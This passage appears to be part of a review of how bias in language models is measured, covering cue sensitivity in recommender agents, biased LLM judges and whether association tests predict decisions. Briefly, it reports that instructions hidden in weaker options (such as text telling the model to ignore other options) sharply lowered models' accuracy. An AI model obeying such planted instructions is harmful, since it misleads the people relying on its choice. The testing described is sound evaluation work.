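In the study, DeepSeek's choices initially varied unusually widely between runs for some groups of tools because the company had replaced the model without notice before one of the later runs. The researchers had used a general address that always serves the latest model. When they repeated all the runs with one version, the extra variation disappeared. In a hypothetical case of such a change, if the old version chooses a tool 30% of the time in two runs and the new one chooses it 60% of the time in the third, the standard deviation is 17 percentage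 points, even if each version is perfectly consistent.

### Recommendations and irrelevant cues

When one option really is better, a test can check whether the agent finds it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, gave models sets of papers, products or job applicants in which one option was slightly better than the rest. They then added a cue to one of the weaker options, such as a claim that a paper came from a famous laboratory. The table shows how often three of the models chose the best option before and after:

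| Cue added to a weaker option | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper from a famous laboratory | 95.0% → 57.0% | 94.0% → 84.0% | 85.0% → 68.0% |
| Product with very high sales | 84.0% → 55.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
| Applicant recommended by a chief executive | 83.5% → 41.5% | 82.0% → 73.5% | 80.0% → 74.5% |
| Applicant with a competing job offer | 76.5% → 83.5% | 82.0% → 86.0% | 80.0% → 88.0% |

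The smaller changes are hard to interpret. In the hiring task, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any cue ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% across the tests of seven cues. Something other than the cues must have differed between those tests, so a change of a few points may not be due to the cue, though a fall of 42 points is much harder to dismiss.

Some of the cues were also arguably relevant. A chief executive's recommendation is some evidence that an applicant is good, and the model had no information showing that the researchers had invented it. Another cue was an applicant's history rewritten to include a degree from MIT and a senior job at Google, which most recruiters would count as qualifications. The clearest failures came from text instructing the model to ignore the other options, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in the shopping task from 86.5% to 40.5%.

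Cues mattered most when the options were close. Tang and colleagues scored applicants on education, skills and experience. When the best applicant met one more criterion than the others, an instruction hidden in a weaker application lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 61.5%. When the best applicant met two more, accuracy stayed at 99.0%, so a test with only obvious cases would have missed the problem.

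When the prompt warned GPT-4o to guard against such cues, high sales claims lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 19.5. For the housing office, a comparable cue would be a tenant's remark that a councillor is following the case. The office could add that remark to borderline messages and count how many the model then classifies as urgent. Without this test, tenants who know which phrases get attention would move ahead of those who don't.

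### When the scorer is biased

Many of these measures use a second model to score the text, and that model may itself be biased. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that software misidentified African American English as non-English more often than it did standard American English. They also warn that classifiers can mistake dialect or slang for aggression. Measures that use such a classifier could indicate bias where there is none.

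Suppose 2% of the agent's replies are rude, both to first-language tenants and to second-language tenants. If the scorer catches 80% of the rude replies in each group but wrongly flags 5% of polite replies to first-language tenants and 10% of those to second-language tenants, the measured rates of rudeness are 6.5% and 11.4%.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum got almost the same results with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o as scorers, but this doesn't rule out scorer bias because the two models may share a bias.

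A better answer is to compare the scorer with people and correct it. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), from October, does this for models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers from their own family of models. The paper treats each of these as a calibration error within a group of comparisons. If *f* is the judge's confidence in the first answer and *Y* is 1 when people preferred it and 0 otherwise, the bias for a group *g* is

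bias(*g*) = the largest value of |average of (*Y* − *f*)| over bands of confidence

If, among comparisons in which the first answer is longer, the judge's confidence in that answer averages 80% in one confidence band but people prefer it only 65% of the time, the error in that band is 15 points. The correction method looks for such errors in many groups at once. It takes the judge's confidence, an embedding of the difference between the two answers and a set of human preferences, and learns to adjust the confidence. It doesn't need a list of groups beforehand, though listing the known ones reduced the remaining errors further.

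The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter judge and five datasets of 709 to about 74,000 comparisons. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. A correction changes accuracy only when it changes the judge's choice. If it reverses 10% of choices and assigns 65% confidence to each new one, accuracy should rise by 0.10 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 3 percentage points, provided that the new confidence is accurate.

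The amount of labelled data limits how well the method works. On the smallest dataset, the error for position was still 13.4% after correction. The guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, which for the housing office might include speakers of less common languages. Like the corrections for labels, the method doesn't remove bias in the human judgements, such as a preference for long answers.

The same approach would work for scoring the agent's replies, whether the scorer is a toxicity classifier, a chat model or a typed decision model. Staff could rate a random sample of replies to each group of tenants without seeing who had written in. The office would then calculate the scorer's errors for each group and correct the averages, as Ludwig and colleagues did for labels. Staff should judge whether a reply is clear and courteous to the person who receives it, because a reply that seems polite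 to a fluent reader may be hard for a second-language tenant to follow.

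## Whether the measures predict actual decisions

The housing office could run many embedding-based and probability-based tests before its staff had labelled any messages. The results would be useful only if they helped predict which messages the model marks urgent. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether such tests predict a model's decisions, partly because their studies have compared different things.

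### From association to decision

Anyone who reads a stereotype score as a warning about decisions relies on three premises:

1. The model has learned an association, for example between second-language English and minor complaints.
2. The association survives when someone adapts the model to a task, by writing a prompt or training it further.
3. The surviving association changes decisions.

Together, the second and third premises form the bias transfer hypothesis, a term that *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Steed and colleagues (2022). The hypothesis is that biases a model picks up in pre-training reappear as harmful behaviour in the adapted model.

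Each premise can be true while the next is false. The association might disappear once the prompt defines "urgent" as a risk of injury or serious damage within a day. It might also persist but lower the probability of "urgent" only slightly, changing no labels because real emergencies score far above the threshold.

A low score doesn't show that the model will treat people fairly either. A model with no prejudice about tenants who write in a second language could still treat them worse because it misunderstands phrases like "lamp make sparks".

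### Early studies of fine-tuned models

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They trained two kinds of word embedding, word2vec and fastText, and made versions with stronger and weaker stereotypes. To do this, they either removed selected sentences from the training text or moved pairs of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart in the finished embeddings.

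The researchers then built classifiers and other systems on each version. Some detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Others identified whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", where a system that relies on stereotypes would choose the nurse. Across hundreds of trained models, they compared WEAT effect sizes with gaps in precision and recall between groups. The correlation was moderately high in a few conditions, but absent or negative in most.

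Part of the problem was a mismatch between the word lists and the tasks. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with words taken from the tasks' own test data. The correlations became moderate to high on the pronoun task but stayed weak or absent on the hate speech task. Even on the pronoun task, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero could produce an F1 gap of about 0.1.

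In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They fine-tuned the models to detect toxic or hateful text, and also had 12 of them write text. For gender differences, the table gives the correlations between these results and CEAT, the association test that uses words in context. The first version of CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, and the second used words typical of toxic and non-toxic comments.

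| Result on the task | CEAT with pleasantness words | CEAT with toxicity words |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Errors in detecting hate speech | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | −0.46 |

Changing the words made CEAT a good predictor of the toxicity of generated text, but it remained a poor predictor of classification errors, which are what the housing office would want to know about.

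These correlations also don't reflect which group a model treats worse. Cao and colleagues summarised each model by the variance of its scores across groups, so two measures could correlate perfectly even if one showed a disadvantage for women and the other a disadvantage for men.

Other studies from the period also had mixed results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five models on short biographies labelled with the person's occupation. Bias on that task correlated strongly with one variant of WEAT and less strongly with CrowS-Pairs. With only five models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

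*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation that earlier research had found when both measures used the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure used a different dataset, *r*² fell to 0.025 (a correlation of about 0.16). *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) found no correlation across the most widely used models of the time and argued that there was no reason to expect one.

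*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) offers some contrary evidence. It reduced bias in a language model and then fine-tuned the model on a new task without further correction. The paper reports that the reduction in bias could carry over to the new task, in experiments on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronouns.

Most of these studies used fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights and exposes it to any differences between groups in the new labels. Most users of off-the-shelf models only write a prompt, so the results may not apply to them.

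### Bias before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues studied prompting directly and used the same measure throughout. They tested four instruction-tuned models on 3,160 sentences from WinoBias, a set of pronoun problems that each mention two occupations. In half the sentences, the pronoun is ambiguous and could refer to either person. In the rest, only one reading makes sense.

The researchers measured selection bias, which is the rate at which a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male, minus the rate when it is female. If a model picks "farmer" for 80% of male pronouns and 50% of female ones, its selection bias for "farmer" is 30 percentage points. The researchers calculated this first from the model's ordinary next-word predictions, then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts.

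For every model, the scores for the 40 occupations before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher, and at 0.97 or higher when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about other characteristics, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The researchers also tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently.

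These correlations measure the pattern of bias across occupations, not its size. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the selection bias, regardless of direction, fell from 21.96% to 9.88% when the researchers used a prompt without examples. The correlation would have been exactly 1 if the score for every occupation had shrunk by the same proportion, so a model's bias can fall by more than half while its pattern of stereotypes stays the same.

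How much the bias shrank depended on whether the sentence had a right answer. The table compares ordinary next-word predictions with prompts that included solved examples:

| Model | Ambiguous sentences | Unambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.01% → 45.93% | 27.73% → 5.55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.37% → 19.58% | 5.55% → 2.77% |
| Falcon 40B | 39.73% → 38.76% | 19.20% → 15.38% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.72% → 45.53% | 22.40% → 12.77% |

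When the prompt included examples, Llama 3 8B mostly stopped using the stereotype if the sentence made the answer clear, but used it as much as before when the answer was ambiguous.

This is good evidence for the second premise but weaker evidence for the third. Both measurements used the same sentences and almost the same question, so a high correlation is less surprising than it would be between a stereotype score and a hiring decision. Sivakumar and colleagues also make no causal claim.

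### Strong associations with little effect

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested the third premise with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest a wealthy family. The August study gave eight models ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames tested whether a model was reacting to status or just to an unusual name.

In the association test, each model divided 100 points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. In the decision test, the models scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and without a name, while the evidence stayed the same.

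| Model | Extra points for high status, elite minus common | Effect on decisions, standard deviations | Within ±0.10, by equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 | Yes |
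| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 | No |

Gemini had the strongest association and no measurable preference for elite applicants. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations and the largest effect, though still a small one. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to rule out an effect larger than the margin.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.201. Eight models can't settle much. The usual way to get a 95% interval is to convert the correlation *r* to

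*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. Here *z* is 0.204 and 1.96 standard errors are 0.877, so *z* could lie between −0.673 and 1.080. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The data are compatible with a strong positive relationship, a fairly strong negative one or none at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 29 models.

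The sign of the correlation is also uncertain. Abdullah X used differences in raw scores, but the models scored the profiles on very different scales. With the standardised effects in the table, the correlation is −0.19. A finer comparison, using ten pairs of surnames in each model, gave a correlation of 0.065.

The decision effects are more informative than the correlation. In five models, the effect was too small to matter by the study's standard, yet four of those five had a strong association. For these tasks, inferring discrimination from the association scores would have been wrong.

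The study doesn't show that such associations are always harmless. Every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, so a surname could add little. Removing the instructions on how to weigh that evidence made no clear difference, but the researcher didn't test removing the evidence. The researcher had also planned to repeat some runs, try the prompts in English and compare providers, but cancelled these checks when spending went 35 cents over budget.

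The association score also depends on the prompt. When a second prompt let the models reply that a surname alone was not enough information, GPT-5.4 Mini and three other models gave that reply every time. Gemini still inferred high status from every elite surname but declined to infer status from any of the others.

### Removing a stereotype before the task

Correlations can't show what would happen to a model's decisions if someone removed the association. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) tried removing such associations from small versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi. They used questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, which a model could answer with "women" or "men". They then trained the models further, lowering the probability of the stereotyped answer, raising that of the other and penalising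 any gap between the two.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap fell from 0.560 to 0.059. The researchers then fine-tuned the original and altered models to make yes-or-no predictions from personal records. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, the "yes" rates for men and women differed by 30.8 percentage points in the original model and 30.3 in the altered one. The alteration had removed about 90% of the measured stereotype but narrowed the gap in decisions by less than 2%.

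One reason is that most of this gap probably came from the data. Logistic regression without a language model produced a gap of 32.6 points on the same records. Any classifier trained on the labels in those records will tend to reproduce the differences they contain.

The direction of the changes was more encouraging than their size. Arzaghi and colleagues compared three fairness measures on three datasets for each of the three models, and the measures improved in 23 of the 27 comparisons. The gaps in "yes" rates and equalized odds each narrowed in eight of nine cases, and the gap in accuracy narrowed in seven of nine. If each gap were equally likely to narrow or widen, at least eight of nine would narrow about 2% of the time, and at least seven would narrow about 9% of the time.

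These calculations treat the nine cases as independent, although the cases involve only three models and three datasets. The calculations also ignore the size of each change. On a set of German credit records, Llama's gap in "yes" rates more than doubled, from 5.0 to 11.8 points. Arzaghi and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish a direct or monotonic relationship, meaning one in which less stereotyping always makes decisions fairer. The extra training could also have changed the models in other ways that affected their decisions.

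### Consistency and calibration as warning signs

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether models with repeatable answers and calibrated probabilities are also less biased. They ran the test in October on eight typed decision models, including Jev. The models judged which of two answers to a question was better, and the researchers then added a cue, such as a claim that most people preferred the worse answer.

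The researchers took the share of verdicts that changed when they added the cue and subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the request without it. If a cue changes 26% of verdicts and repetition changes 10%, the excess is 16 percentage points. They counted a model as biased in a test if the 95% interval for its excess lay entirely above 5 points. In one test, the cue broke the reasoning in the better answer, so verdicts should have changed, and the researchers counted those that didn't.

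Every model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and one was biased in eight. Six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when they received the same prompt again, but they were still biased. The least consistent model, Solar Decide, had the fewest detected biases, mainly because random changes in its verdicts made the intervals too wide to tell whether it was biased in the other tests.

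Calibration was no better a predictor. ECE and the Brier score, two measures that reflect calibration, had rank correlations with the average excess that ranged from −0.36 to 0.40, and the sign changed between the study's two sets of questions. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant, so these results don't rule out a relationship, but they are too weak for a buyer to rely on one.

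Jev is well calibrated but can still show a large bias. On questions with a definite answer, its calibration error was only 0.03, but on 150 of those questions its accuracy fell from 100% to 27% when the better answer had an emotional tone. The researchers measured calibration on the original prompts, which is weak evidence of how the model responds to a cue those prompts don't contain. Part of the fall may be reasonable. Both answers to each question were correct and the better one was just clearer, so an emotional rewrite could have removed its advantage.

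Testing only the base model would not have revealed every problem in the models built on it. When a note said that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than it did when the same question was simply repeated. Two typed decision models built on it, Perplexity Decider and Clef, changed 26 and 27 more per 100. Their developers' training may have created this bias, but Qwen also wrote an explanation before each verdict and the other two did not, which could also account for the difference.

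Notes that gave an assistant an identity, such as "Black" or "Female", changed no more verdicts than a note describing it as a software engineer. This result may not carry over to real text. Lukassen and colleagues caution that a label in an added sentence is very different from the way identity appears there, for instance through names or dialect.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies compared measures of different things. An association between women and family words has no obvious bearing on whether a classifier mistakes a tweet about women for hate speech, so a low correlation between the two isn't surprising. The type of test may also matter. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) cites research in which the associations a model stated in reply to prompts predicted biased behaviour better than tests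 of its internal representations did. The null results it reviews came from tests of internal representations. The type of test can't be the whole explanation, because the Chilean study also used prompts and found almost no effect on decisions.

Studies also differ in whether they compare cases within one model or compare several models. Imagine three models that each have a stereotype about nurses and farmers but none about clerks. Positive numbers favour men:

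| Model | Association: nurse, clerk, farmer | Bias in decisions: nurse, clerk, farmer |
|---|---|---|
| A | −60, 0, 60 | −6, 0, 6 |
| B | −40, 0, 40 | −12, 0, 12 |
| C | −20, 0, 20 | −18, 0, 18 |

Within each model, strength of association and decisions have a correlation of 1. Across the models, average strength of association and average bias have a correlation of −1, because the model with the weakest stereotypical associations makes the most biased decisions. Sivakumar and colleagues reported correlations within models, and most of the earlier studies reported correlations across models. The housing office could use a correlation within a model to decide which messages to test, but only a correlation across models would help it choose between products.

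The models may also differ too little for even a good measure to rank them easily. For the typed decision models, the choice of test explained 25% of the variation in how far a cue moved the probabilities, and the choice of model explained 1.4%.

An association can influence a decision most when the evidence doesn't settle it, as the pronoun sentences showed. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 60%, and 3% of those above 90%. These figures exclude two tests, emotional tone and invented citations on the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts. The office should therefore include vague messages, such as "boiler making noise again", when it tests for bias.

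The last explanation is measurement noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences and not error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.8 × √0.30, or 0.44.

Reliabilities this low are easy to get. With 100 urgent messages from each group, the office's estimate of the gap in recall had a standard error of about 5 points. If the true gaps also have a standard deviation of 5 points across the available models, half the variance in the measured gaps is error, and the reliability is 0.5.

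Noise could hide a relationship between associations and decisions across the eight models in the Chilean study, but it doesn't explain why five of them had effects so close to zero. Noise also tends to lower correlations, so the 0.94 correlation for gender means that both measures were fairly reliable, at least for ranking occupations within a model.

A researcher who knows the reliabilities of both measures can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. This doesn't help much with few models. An observed correlation of 0.44 across eight models has a 95% interval from about −0.38 to 0.87, and the correction widens that interval by the same factor as it increases the estimate.
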